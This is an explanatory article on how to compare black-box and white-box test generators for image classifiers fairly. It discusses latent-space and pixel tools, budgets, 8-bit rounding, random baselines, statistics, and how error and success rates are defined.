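Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the scores of the original and rival classes. If an image of a 4 scores 0.55 for "4" and 0.43 for "9", the result is 0.12. A tie gives 0. A second objective favours combinations of weights that differ from earlier ones. The rival class can change if another boundary turns out to be closer.

Choosing a rival class helps keep the search near the original class. On CIFAR-10, the original class fell out of the classifier's top two for none of Mimicry's final images and 30% of SINVAD's. On ten ImageNet classes, it fell out for 7% of Mimicry's images and 59% of SINVAD's. However, Mimicry aims for a tie rather than an error, so the classifier may still label the final image correctly. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) varies Mimicry's design by pulling latent vectors towards their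 average.

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) describes Feature Perturbations, a method that also searches inside a generative model, though the published version is white-box. It generates an image of a chosen class and then adjusts the activations in the first six of the generator's 18 layers, which mostly control high-level features. It finds these adjustments by following gradients back through both the classifier under test and the generator. A black-box version would need to replace the gradients with a search based on scores.

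The method is still relevant here because it can generate images that a search within the usual limits on pixel changes could not. Dunn and colleagues trained a classifier to tell palaces from castles by whether the sky was clear or cloudy. In 67% of the tests that began with one building and 73% of those that began with the other, the sky visibly changed in the direction that exposed the classifier's reliance on it. All the generated images in a sample of 1,000 exceeded the usual pixel limits.

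Two classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes correctly labelled 56% and 53% of the images whose pixels had been changed to fool another network, but only 27% and 24% of the images from Feature Perturbations. Latent and pixel searches therefore seem to find partly different weaknesses.

A latent search cannot find faults in images that its generative model does not produce. Dunn and colleagues trained another classifier to treat fruit with leaves as oranges and fruit without leaves as lemons. Tests that began with an orange revealed the fault 69% of the time, compared with 11% for tests that began with a lemon. Dunn and colleagues suggest that this is because the generator rarely produces lemons surrounded by leaves.

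### Mixing a seed with another class

ARGUS, by Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, needs no feedback from the classifier while it makes images. It encodes a seed and an image from another class, then mixes their latent vectors:

*z* = λ · *z*_other + (1 − λ) · *z*_seed

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the other image's share. Too large a share can turn the picture into the other class.

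Before decoding the mixture, ARGUS passes it through a vector quantiser, which replaces each latent vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook, so that the decoder receives familiar values. Suppose the seed's vector is (1.0, 0.2), the other vector is (0.0, 1.2), and the codebook contains (1.0, 0.2), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.1, 1.1). With λ = 0.3, the mixture is (0.7, 0.5), and the quantiser changes it to (0.7, 0.6). With λ = 0.1, the mixture is (0.9, 0.3), and the quantiser changes it back to the seed's vector, so the mixing has no effect. The encoder usually represents an image with many such vectors, and a small λ may change some of them but not others.

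ARGUS also trains two discriminators to keep its images realistic. The first learns to distinguish original latent vectors from mixed ones by reducing this loss:

−[log *D*(*z*_seed) + log(1 − *D*(*z*))]

*D*(*z*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the vector *z* is original. The encoder trains against the discriminator by reducing −log *D*(*z*) for mixed vectors, which is small when the discriminator gives them a high probability of being original. The second discriminator is used in the same way to distinguish seed images from decoded mixtures. Duan and colleagues report error rates of up to about 62%.

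LATTE, which the same three researchers published in June 2026, uses a similar method without the discriminators. It encodes a seed and many images from other classes, called anchors. It divides the line from the seed to each anchor into ten equal steps, moves the seed's latent vector a few steps along it (three by default, equivalent to λ = 0.3 in ARGUS), and quantises and decodes the result. Each pair of seed and anchor gives one image, so LATTE can produce images in large batches without waiting for the classifier's outputs, but it cannot use those outputs to identify the most useful anchors.

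Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with SINVAD and Mimicry on six classifiers. They used 100 correctly classified seeds for each classifier, allowed 10,000 generated images per seed and counted changes of label as failures.

| Classifier | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
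| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE found 9% to 29% more failures than Mimicry and produced the widest range of wrong labels. It found at least one failure for every seed, while Mimicry did so for 98% or 99% of seeds and SINVAD for 29% to 44%. For LeNet-4, making and testing 10,000 images took LATTE 8.7 seconds, SINVAD 11.8 seconds and Mimicry 38.3 seconds.

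The paper does not make clear whether the failure counts are totals or averages per seed. With a million images per classifier, LATTE's failure rate on LeNet-4 would be 0.3% if the counts are totals and about 30% if they are averages. Averages seem more likely, because the reported times are for 10,000 images. The paper also gives two different failure counts for LeNet-5 at the same default setting, 2,875 in the main results and more than 4,300 in the discussion of step sizes.

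Even if the counts are right, they do not show that moving towards anchors is a better search method, because the three tools also use different generative models. Duan and colleagues describe the results as comparisons of complete testing pipelines. Mimicry is also at a disadvantage when only changed labels count, because it aims to reach a tie.

Duan and colleagues used a separate image-recognition network to measure how far the failing images had moved from their seeds. A distance of 0 means that the network's descriptions of the two images match. The average distance on MNIST was 0.112 for LATTE, 0.135 for SINVAD and 0.159 for Mimicry. The order was the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the differences between tools were smaller than or similar to the variation within each tool.

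They also varied the number of steps from one to five. The number of failures levelled off after three or four steps, while the distance from the seed kept growing. They did not report results for zero steps, which would show how many labels change only because encoding and decoding alter the seed.

A further experiment counted disagreements between classifiers on 10,000 generated images for each of three pairs. On MNIST, LATTE produced 2,756 disagreements, compared with 718 for the better of two other latent-space tools. The two MNIST classifiers had accuracies of 99.04% and 98.67%, so they could disagree on at most 2.3% of ordinary test images. LATTE clearly finds images that are much harder to classify, but the count does not show whether they are clear digits or ambiguous ones.

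### Redrawing the outline of a digit

DeepJanus, described in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), changes the shape of a digit. A tracing program first converts the image into smooth curves, each with a start point, an end point and control points that determine how it bends. DeepJanus then moves one point slightly and redraws the digit as a 28-by-28-pixel image. The move might lengthen a stroke or nearly close a loop.

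DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar digits on opposite sides of a boundary. It begins with two copies of a seed and alters one. For each copy, it subtracts the highest score among the wrong classes from the score for the expected class. A 4 with scores of 0.55 for "4" and 0.43 for "9" gets 0.12. If its partner scores 0.40 for "4" and 0.58 for "9", it gets −0.18. The product of the two values is negative, which means the classifier labels one copy correctly and the other incorrectly.

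DeepJanus also rewards pairs whose members are close to each other but far from the pairs it has already saved. If a new pair is too similar to a saved one, DeepJanus keeps only the pair whose members are closer together. The saved pairs therefore cover different parts of the boundary. A developer can then check how distorted a digit has to be before the classifier gets it wrong.

This method needs class scores but no generative model. However, it can change only what the curves describe. The tracing program first turns every pixel black or white, which does little harm to a digit but removes most of the information in a photograph. A dog's outline leaves out its fur, shadows and background, so DeepJanus could not redraw a realistic photograph from it. Weißl and colleagues ran DeepJanus on MNIST, pictures of clothing and photographed house numbers, but could not use it on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

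Someone would have to build a suitable model for each new domain, which is practical where simulators already exist. For example, Riccio and Tonella tested a self-driving network by moving points along the centre line of a virtual road to change its shape.

### Costs that a query count hides

Testers often compare tools by allowing each the same number of queries to the classifier. This count leaves out the work of preparing a generative model. Weißl and colleagues had to train three StyleGANs for Mimicry because no suitable ones were available for MNIST, clothing or house numbers. Duan and colleagues exclude such training from the times they report for LATTE because a tester can train the model once and reuse it.

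How much work testers save by reusing images depends on the tool. ARGUS and LATTE generate images without feedback from the classifier, so testers can use the same images on later versions until the data change. BET, SINVAD, Mimicry and DeepJanus use one classifier's outputs to guide their search, so a new version normally requires a new search.

A query count also leaves out the images needed to train a generative model. Weißl and colleagues note that a recent survey calls methods that need the training and test data "data-box" rather than black-box.

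Finally, the time per query varies widely. Weißl and colleagues measured how long each tool took for 15,000 iterations:

| Tool | MNIST | ImageNet (ten classes) | Generator's trainable parameters (MNIST, ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | 79.0 seconds | 412.6 seconds | 21 million, 158 million |
| SINVAD | 3.3 seconds | 7.8 seconds | 4 million, 79 million |
| DeepJanus | 3.9 seconds | Not applicable | None |

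For the same number of iterations, Mimicry took about 24 times as long as SINVAD on MNIST and 53 times as long on ImageNet. DeepJanus was fast on MNIST, but on images of house numbers it averaged 105 seconds and its times varied widely, because its changes often had no effect on the traced curves.

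## Giving both kinds the same model, seeds, budget and limits

The generators described so far come from different research groups, run in different software, are built for different classifiers and stop under different conditions. A tester who downloads two of them and runs both unchanged will measure all these differences along with the difference in access. To avoid this, the tester has to make several choices before generating any images, beginning with the classifier.

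### The same weights in two frameworks

Neural networks run in frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and a generator written for one usually cannot use a classifier saved in the other. Riccio and Tonella had this problem with their five tools, because DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepJanus use TensorFlow, while SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use PyTorch.

One solution is to retrain the same architecture in the second framework. This is simple, but training normally starts from random weights, so it produces a classifier that makes different errors, even if the accuracy is the same. Riccio and Tonella instead rebuilt the networks in PyTorch and copied the original weights into them. This takes more work, but all the tools then test what should be the same classifier.

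The converted copy still needs checking. *An Orchestrated Empirical Study on Deep Learning Frameworks and Platforms* (2018) found that converted networks all gave the same predictions on the test data, but it also found a possible bug in the conversion software. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) reports an image that a network labelled 0 in TensorFlow and 8 in CNTK, another framework. The two versions differed only slightly in the first activation layers, but deeper layers can amplify such differences. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that conversion had a negligible effect on accuracy but sometimes changed the networks' outputs considerably.

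Equal accuracy is therefore a weak check, especially because test generators look for images near class boundaries, where a tiny numerical difference can change the label. The tester should compare the two copies' labels and scores image by image, on the test set and on a few hundred generated images. If an image fails on one copy and passes on the other, the port may be faulty. The tester can also score every tool's final images on one reference copy.

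The code that prepares images for the network can also differ. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the classifier rescales. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) gives two formulas for versions of the same network, Inception-v3. One turns black and white into −0.5 and 0.5, and the other turns them into −1 and 1, so using the wrong formula halves or doubles the contrast of every image.

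### Beyond convolutional networks

Wang and colleagues, Mzoughi and colleagues, and Riccio and Tonella all tested convolutional networks, such as LeNet, VGG and ResNet, so their results are not direct evidence about other kinds of model. These include vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, and multimodal models, which combine images with text.

Testing tools may rank differently on different classifiers, because classifiers can rely on different features. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, 2026) presents Detect, a tool that changes individual image features through a latent space and records which changes affect the classifier. Fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tended to depend too much on local cues, such as features that often appear together, while weakly supervised transformers tended to rely on global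 features, such as the surroundings. The two groups differed in training as well as architecture, so architecture may not fully explain the difference. Either way, a tool that changes small regions could outrank one that changes the whole scene on one group but not on the other.

Some tools also depend on the network's architecture. BET's rationale concerns convolution kernels, and Mzoughi and colleagues had to modify DeepHunter's coverage measurements before they worked on EfficientNetB3, a newer convolutional network. A comparison that aims for general conclusions should include at least one transformer and report each architecture separately. An average across architectures would hide any change in the tools' ranking, which would be the most useful result.

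### Choosing and repeating seeds

All tools should start from the same seeds, and the classifier should label every seed correctly, because otherwise a tool could record an error without changing the image. With latent-space tools, encoding and decoding a seed can be enough to change the label the classifier gives it. The tester can check for this by encoding and decoding each seed without altering it, then remove the seeds whose label changes from every tool's set and report how many there were.

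Mimicry and Feature Perturbations generate their own starting images, so they cannot use the same seeds. The tester can at least give them the same number of starting images from each class.

Published comparisons vary widely in the number and range of seeds they use. Wang and colleagues used 5,000 randomly selected images from each dataset. Riccio and Tonella used only one class per dataset, either the digit 5 or pizza, to limit computation. This is reasonable for a small study, but a tool that works well on 5s may work badly on 1s. Using equal numbers of seeds from every class would reveal such differences.

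Repeating an experiment shows how much its result depends on chance. Mzoughi and colleagues divided their 1,000 seeds for each dataset into ten groups of 100 and treated each group as a separate experiment, so their results vary with both the choice of seeds and the random steps in each search. A tester can separate these two effects by running the same seeds several times with different random numbers. If a tool uses a generative model, some of these runs should also retrain that model. If the ranking of the tools changes from run to run, the comparison needs more seeds or more runs.

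### What to count as the budget

A black-box query takes one forward pass, which runs an image through the network to produce scores. A typical gradient step also takes a backward pass. The tester can set the budget in several ways:

| Budget | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Suits an outside service that charges per image | Ignores backward passes |
| Forward plus backward passes | Counts the network's work for both kinds of tool | Ignores work outside the network |
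| Wall-clock time | Measures how long the tester waits | Depends on hardware and on how efficient the code is |
| Time including generator training | Includes the cost of preparation | Depends on how many seeds share that cost |

The number of search steps is a poor substitute for any of these because one step can involve several passes. Differential testing, for example, needs at least two forward passes per image.

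Riccio and Tonella set no budget and collected the same number of failing images from each tool, 100 for digits and 20 for ImageNet. This let them compare how many of those images were valid, but it doesn't show which tool finds errors with less work.

### How AttackBench equalises budgets

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based adversarial attacks on nine classifiers, including one vision transformer. A software wrapper around the classifier counts every forward and backward pass. Each attack gets 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The wrapper stops an attack that exceeds this limit, and the benchmark keeps the best image the attack found. Many attack programs instead return their last image, even when an earlier one was better.

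To rank the attacks, the benchmark measures how quickly accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. It plots the share of images that the classifier still gets right against the size of the change and takes the area *A* under the curve. A stronger attack gives a smaller area. An ideal reference, with area *A*\*, uses the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each image. The score is:

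optimality = (*ρ* · *ε*₀ − *A*) / (*ρ* · *ε*₀ − *A*\*)

Here *ρ* is the accuracy on unchanged images, and *ε*₀ is the change at which the reference reduces accuracy to zero. If *ρ* is 0.9, *ε*₀ is 10 and the reference has an area of 3, an attack with an area of 4.5 scores (9 − 4.5) / (9 − 3), or 0.75.

This score rewards small pixel changes, so it does not suit latent-space tools or testers who want many different errors. The wrapper, however, would work for any test generator. It could also enforce the access rules by giving black-box tools only labels or scores, not gradients.

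### When the ranking reverses

The benchmark's results show how much the method of counting matters. The figures below are for two gradient-based attacks, EAD and APGD, as implemented in the ART software library and tested on CIFAR-10 with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes.

| Cost | EAD | APGD | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 334 | 822 | EAD |
| Backward passes | 1,665 | 354 | APGD |
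| All passes | 1,999 | 1,176 | APGD |
| Running time | 295.7 seconds | 456.9 seconds | EAD |

APGD used about 2.5 times as many forward passes as EAD. Including backward passes makes EAD's total 70% higher, but EAD also took less time. Cinà and colleagues measured these times on a shared computer cluster, so other work may have affected them.

Both attacks are white-box, but the same reversal can happen between a white-box and a black-box tool. If a gradient tool needs 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes to find an error and a black-box tool needs 1,500 queries, the gradient tool uses fewer queries (1,000 against 1,500) but more total passes (2,000 against 1,500).

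Training time can also reverse a ranking. Using ten seeds on MNIST, Mzoughi and colleagues measured an average of 57.6 seconds per image for SINVAD and 2.15 for DeepHunter. They attribute SINVAD's slow result mainly to training its generative model, but do not give the training time separately. If training took 570 of the 576 seconds in total, the search took 0.6 seconds per seed. SINVAD's average would then fall to 1.17 seconds with 1,000 seeds, and it would be faster than DeepHunter from 368 seeds onward.

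For most comparisons, the fairest main budget is the total number of passes per seed, counted outside the tool. The tester should also report running time on the same hardware and, separately, training time and the number of training images. Recording results at several points, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 passes, shows whether one tool starts quickly and another catches up. If a tool regularly stops with most of its budget unused, its stopping rule may be why it finds few errors.

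### Limits on how far an image may change

For tools that edit pixels, an L∞ cap works well because it limits the largest change to any pixel value and applies in the same way to BET's patches and to gradient steps. The tester should state the cap in brightness levels out of 255, because a cap of 0.05 allows a change of 12.75 levels if pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, but only 6.4 if they run from −1 to 1.

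Wang and colleagues tried several caps and chose 13 levels because all the tools performed relatively well at that cap. This avoids a cap at which one tool hardly works, but it lets the results influence the choice of cap. Trying the caps on separate seeds would reduce this problem, and reporting results for several caps would show whether the ranking depends on the cap.

An L∞ cap has no direct counterpart in latent space. Suppose a decoder moves a white digit one pixel to the right on a black background. Some pixels at the edges of the strokes change from 0 to 1, the largest change possible, yet the digit is just as easy to read. Limiting latent distance instead would not solve the problem, because each generative model has its own scale. The same distance might thicken a stroke in one model and turn a 4 into a 9 in another.

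Another common measure is L2, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, but the same L2 distance allows a smaller average change per pixel in a larger image. On a 0-to-1 scale, an L2 distance of 10 spread evenly over an MNIST digit changes each pixel by 0.36. The same distance spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph changes each value by 0.026. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* notes that researchers have not established an L2 threshold below which people are unlikely to notice a difference.

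It is better to compare pixel tools with latent-space tools at settings where their failing images keep the seed's label equally often. To find those settings, the tester runs each tool at several strengths, using whatever limit suits its design, and has people judge a random sample of the failing images from each run. The numbers below are invented to show the method, and each row uses the same number of passes.

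| Tool and setting | Failing images | Share that keep the seed's label | Failing images that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel tool, cap of 13 levels | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Latent-space tool, short steps | 400 | 95% | 380 |
| Latent-space tool, long steps | 1,500 | 50% | 750 |

The latent-space tool with long steps has the highest raw total, but half its images may not be errors. At the matched level of 95%, the pixel tool finds 2.5 times as many failing images as the latent-space tool.

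Riccio and Tonella's study has a practical method for collecting these judgements. Two people classified each image or said it showed nothing from the dataset, and the researchers discarded images if the two disagreed about their validity. The method is expensive, since testing five tools required 220 people. An automated similarity measure costs less but may not agree with human judgement.

Two tools matched on label preservation can still test quite different weaknesses. For example, one might produce a faintly speckled 4 and the other a 4 with a longer stem, both of which keep their label. If two tools have no level of label preservation in common, the tester should show both sets of results without declaring a winner.

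### Settings and adaptations

Default settings save time and make it harder for a tester to favour one tool, but a tool's developers usually choose them for particular networks and budgets. Cinà and colleagues used defaults for nearly everything but had to shorten an attack called CW. Most versions of it take 10,000 steps and repeat the search several times, far exceeding a budget of 2,000 passes.

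Default settings also vary between implementations of the same method. On CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD had an optimality score of 90.9%, while ART's version scored about 26%. ART restarted the search five times by default and the original only once, so the restarts took up passes that the original used to look for smaller changes. A poor result may therefore be due to the implementation rather than the method.

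Tuning can correct unsuitable defaults, but it may favour the tool that the tester knows best. To limit this, testers should try the same number of settings for every tool, on seeds not used in the final comparison. They can use the same trials to choose a mode for a tool that has several. Mzoughi and colleagues averaged DeepHunter's results over six coverage measures, which penalises the tool for its weaker options. Wang and colleagues tried two coverage strategies for each white-box tool and kept the better results, which may overstate how well those tools perform.

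Some comparisons require a tool to do a job it was not built for. The 2020 black-box study presents DAEGEN, which looks for images on which two networks disagree, and compares it with Simba and Tremba, two black-box attacks on a single network. The study generated the attacks' images with one network, gave them to another and counted those on which the two outputs differed. An image that misled both networks in the same way therefore counted as a failure. This could particularly disadvantage Tremba, which is designed to make changes that carry over between networks. The paper acknowledges that "these techniques were not designed for that purpose".

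Researchers also disagree about whether to change a tool's code. The DAEGEN study used the other tools' code unchanged and dropped datasets that a tool could not handle. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to test one network instead of several, and gave SINVAD a different generative model so that it could produce ImageNet pictures. Changing the code makes a wider comparison possible but can introduce bugs.

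A tester who adapts a tool should first reproduce one of its published results and then check that the modified version still reproduces it. Suspiciously good results need checking too. In Mzoughi and colleagues' experiments, SINVAD had a 100% success rate on ImageNet, but it was producing invalid images, some of them completely black.

### Rounding images to 8 bits

Ordinary image files store each pixel value in 8 bits, which allows 256 brightness levels. Many generators work with fractions and may produce a pixel value of 0.6015, which lies between level 153 (0.6000) and level 154 (0.6039). Saving the image rounds this value to 0.6000. If the classifier's label changes only above 0.6010, the saved image no longer causes the error.

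Bu and colleagues tested 20 tools and found that 14 lost some of their successes after rounding. These are some of the results for ImageNet:

| Tool | Access | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | White-box | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | White-box | 100% | 23% |
| DeepXplore | White-box | 65% | 28% |
| BIM | White-box | 100% | 100% |
| Bandits | Black-box | 94% | 11% |
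| NES-PGD | Black-box | 100% | 53% |
| GenAttack | Black-box | 100% | 91% |

Rounding can affect either kind of tool. Tools that stop just past a class boundary are most at risk, because a tiny change can move the image back across it. BIM, like BET, works in whole brightness levels, so it loses nothing to rounding. Bu and colleagues warn that the tools ran in different settings, so the table is better evidence of what each tool lost than of which is best.

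The simplest policy is to round every final image to the nearest level and classify it again. This is necessary for an accurate count, but if rounding removes an error, the search is already over and the tool cannot recover it. It is fairer to also round images during the search, before each forward pass. Black-box tools then get scores for images that a file can store, and white-box tools can compute gradients at the rounded image.

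*DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each pixel value up or down. A white-box tool may reasonably do this as part of its search, as long as its final images go through the same check as those from the other tools.

The final check should use images reloaded from a lossless format such as PNG, since JPEG compression alters pixel values again. Reporting the number of errors before and after rounding shows how many occurred only on the unrounded images in the tool's memory.

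Bu and colleagues point out that some supposedly black-box tools, including GenAttack, call the classifier's own rescaling code, which an outside tester could not see. A wrapper that accepts only 8-bit images and rescales them itself removes this advantage.

### A random baseline

A comparison should include a tool that makes random changes and ignores the classifier's outputs. Without one, a high error count could mean either that the search is good or that the classifier is fragile and the limits are loose.

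The random baseline should have the same seeds, budget and limits as the tools it is compared with, and make the same types of change. Adding random noise to each pixel is a fair baseline for a tool that can change any pixel freely, but BET should be compared with random patches, and SINVAD with random steps in its latent space. If random patches do nearly as well as BET, most of BET's success comes from using patches rather than from its search. If the random baseline matches every tool, the tester should try tighter limits before ranking the tools.

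### Significance and size of differences

A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This probability is the *p*-value, and the usual threshold is 0.05. Each seed or group of seeds should normally count as one observation in these tests. Ten thousand failing images from one seed are closely related, and treating them as independent would make weak evidence look very strong.

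Mzoughi and colleagues compared error counts with a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. The paired version suits tools that share the same seeds. With ten groups, its smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2 / 2¹⁰, or about 0.002. Riccio and Tonella used Fisher's exact test for yes-or-no outcomes. This test works with small samples but assumes that the samples are independent. When two tools use the same seeds, McNemar's test is better because it uses the seeds on which only one tool succeeded.

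Small samples can hide real differences. If one tool produces 20 valid images out of 20 and another produces 18, Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.49. With thousands of seeds, on the other hand, even a trivial difference can be significant, so the tester should also report an effect size. Mzoughi and colleagues used the Vargha-Delaney measure:

*Â*₁₂ = P(*X* > *Y*) + 0.5 · P(*X* = *Y*)

*Â*₁₂ is the probability that a randomly chosen result from one tool beats a randomly chosen result from the other, counting a tie as half a win. Suppose one tool finds 12, 8, 15 and 9 errors from four seeds and the other finds 7, 10, 6 and 9. Of the 16 pairings, the first tool wins 12 and ties one, so *Â*₁₂ is 12.5 / 16, or 0.78.

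A value of 0.5 means that neither tool tends to do better. Mzoughi and colleagues report "a large effect size" in most cases and give *Â*₁₂ > 0.5 as the criterion, but a value just above 0.5 is a very small effect. Under a common convention, an effect is large when the value is at least about 0.71.

Comparing four tools in pairs on three datasets takes 18 statistical tests for each measure. If the tools were all equally good, about one of the 18 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance. A correction such as Holm's method allows for this by setting stricter thresholds.

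### Checklist

| Step | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Copy the weights, match the preprocessing and score final images with one reference copy | The copies give different labels |
| Architecture | Include a transformer and report each network separately | An average hides a change in ranking |
| Seeds | Use the same correctly classified seeds, balanced across classes | Seeds fail before the search begins |
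| Repetition | Repeat the search and some generator training with new random numbers | The ranking changes between runs |
| Access | Use a wrapper that returns only the permitted information | A black-box tool calls the classifier's internal code |
| Budget | Cap forward plus backward passes per seed | A tool's own count disagrees with the wrapper's |
| Time | Report running time and training time separately | The ranking depends on the number of seeds |
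| Stopping | Let every tool continue after its first error, or stop them all there | A tool leaves most of its budget unused |
| Limits | Use L∞ caps for pixel tools, and match on label preservation across different kinds | One tool has no images at the matched level |
| Settings | Give each tool the same number of trials on separate seeds | Two versions of one method give very different results |
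| Adaptation | Reproduce a published result before and after changing the code | A perfect success rate comes from blank images |
| Rounding | Save as 8-bit PNG, reload and classify again | Many errors disappear |
| Baseline | Run random changes of the same type under the same limits | Random changes do as well as the search |
| Statistics | Test by seed, report effect sizes and correct for multiple tests | Thousands of related images count as independent |

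## Counting the errors a generator finds

Even when two generators run under equal conditions, their ranking can depend on what the tester counts. Let *S* be the number of seeds, *F* the number of seeds that led to at least one failing image, *G* the number of generated images and *E* the number of those images that failed. Three measures are common:

- Error rate = *E* / *G*
- Success rate = *F* / *S*
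- Errors per seed = *E* / *S*

The error rate is the chance that a randomly picked generated image fails. The success rate is the share of starting images, or seeds, that the tool can turn into a failing image. Errors per seed is the average number of failing images a seed yields.

Suppose tool A makes 20 images from each of 100 seeds. Of the 2,000 images, 120 fail, and they come from 72 different seeds. The success rate is 72%, but the error rate is only 6%. Two other invented tools show how the measures can disagree:

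| Tool | Images | Failing images | Seeds that fail | Error rate | Success rate | Errors per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 120 | 72 | 6% | 72% | 1.2 |
| B | 2,000 | 120 | 6 | 6% | 6% | 1.2 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

Tool B finds as many failing images as Tool A, but all of Tool B's come from six seeds. Tool C makes one image per seed, so it wastes the fewest images but finds the fewest errors.

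Each seed that fails contributes at least one failing image, which limits how far the two rates can differ. If a tool makes *n* images from every seed:

error rate ≤ success rate ≤ *n* × error rate

With ten images per seed, a success rate of 72% requires an error rate of at least 7.2%. Readers can check published figures this way.

The success rate also depends heavily on the budget. If every image had an independent 6% chance of failing, the success rate would be 6% after one image per seed, 46% after ten, 71% after 20 and 95% after 50. In practice some seeds are more fragile than others, so the rate rises more slowly, but a large enough budget can still give very different tools a success rate of 100%. In their tests of ARGUS, Duan and colleagues made 30,000 images from each seed. On LeNet-4, ARGUS (with λ = 0.3) and DiffChaser both had a success rate of 100%, but ARGUS had an error rate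 of 45.56%, or about 13,700 errors per seed, while DiffChaser had an error rate of 2.51%, or about 750.

The error rate is also ambiguous, because "generated images" can mean every image a tool tries or only those it returns. If a search tries 500 images and returns only the last one, which is the only one that causes an error, its error rate is 0.2% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

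### One name for two different counts

Duan and colleagues use the terms "error rate" and "success rate" as defined above. Mzoughi and colleagues call the success rate the "defect detection rate" and the error rate the "attack success rate", so "success" refers to seeds in the first paper and to images in the second. The survey by Guo and colleagues lists other names, including "adversary rate" and "number of erroneous behaviors". It found 36 studies of coverage-guided generators that report the number or share of failing images, but only three that report how many seeds those images came from. Readers of the other studies could not distinguish tool A from tool B using the reported figures for failing images.

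Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* that researchers usually compare gradient-based adversarial attacks by their success rates at the same size of change. Which attack does better can depend on the size chosen. On CIFAR-10, the attack MIA did better than BIM when the permitted change was small, but BIM overtook it as success rates neared 100%.

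### Four tools on three datasets

Mzoughi and colleagues compared DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SINVAD. Mzoughi's master's thesis, *Building Robust Deep Learning Models for Visual Perception Tasks* (2025), describes the same experiments in more detail. The pre-trained networks were LeNet-5 for MNIST, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet. For each dataset, all four tools ran with their default settings on the same ten groups of seeds. DeepFault's results are averages over three suspiciousness formulas, and DeepHunter's are averages over its coverage measures. Each tool made as many images as its method normally produces, so the budgets were unequal.

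| Dataset and tool | Success rate | Error rate | LPIPS | Average change | Standard deviation of change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | | |
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.24% | 0.45 | 2.50 | 0.64 | 2.15 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 0.178 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 | 0.52 | 15.6 |
| SINVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 | 1.45 | 57.6 |
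| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| DeepHunter | 72.04% | 5.97% | 0.23 | 4.47 | 1.81 | 46.34 |
| DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 | 0.51 | 0.974 |
| AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 | 0.72 | 25.2 |
| SINVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 28.75 | 4.93 | 87.0 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.27% | 0.22 | 12.26 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 | 0.3 | 743.35 |
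| AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 60.0 |
| SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | Infinite | 0.0 | 540 |

The ranking changes with the dataset. DeepFault came last on MNIST, with 1%, and first on CIFAR-10, with 90%. The 1% may reflect an unsuitable default setting more than a weakness of the method, because DeepFault barely altered the MNIST digits. It changed its seeds there by an average of 0.13, compared with 3.83 for AdvGAN, but made larger changes than AdvGAN on CIFAR-10. Mzoughi offers a more complex explanation, suggesting that DeepFault's way of locating suspicious neurons does not suit a dataset with features as simple as MNIST's.

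The ranking also changes with the measure. On ImageNet, DeepHunter was slightly ahead of AdvGAN by success rate (34.0% against 32.0%) but far behind by error rate (2.27% against 32.0%). DeepHunter's success and error rates imply that it made an average of at least 12 images per seed on CIFAR-10 (72.04% and 5.97%) and about 15 or more on ImageNet. DeepFault and AdvGAN have identical success and error rates on every dataset, which is consistent with making one image per seed. If they did, DeepHunter had a dozen or more attempts at each seed while the other two had one, and its failed attempts lowered its error rate but not its success rate.

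SINVAD's results on CIFAR-10 are harder to explain because its error rate (80.2%) is higher than its success rate (52.3%), which is impossible if every seed produces the same number of images. For both figures to be right, the seeds that failed must have produced, on average, at least 3.7 times as many images as the others. Mzoughi interprets the gap as "a focus on adversarial examples over defect detection", but this does not explain how the error rate could exceed the success rate.

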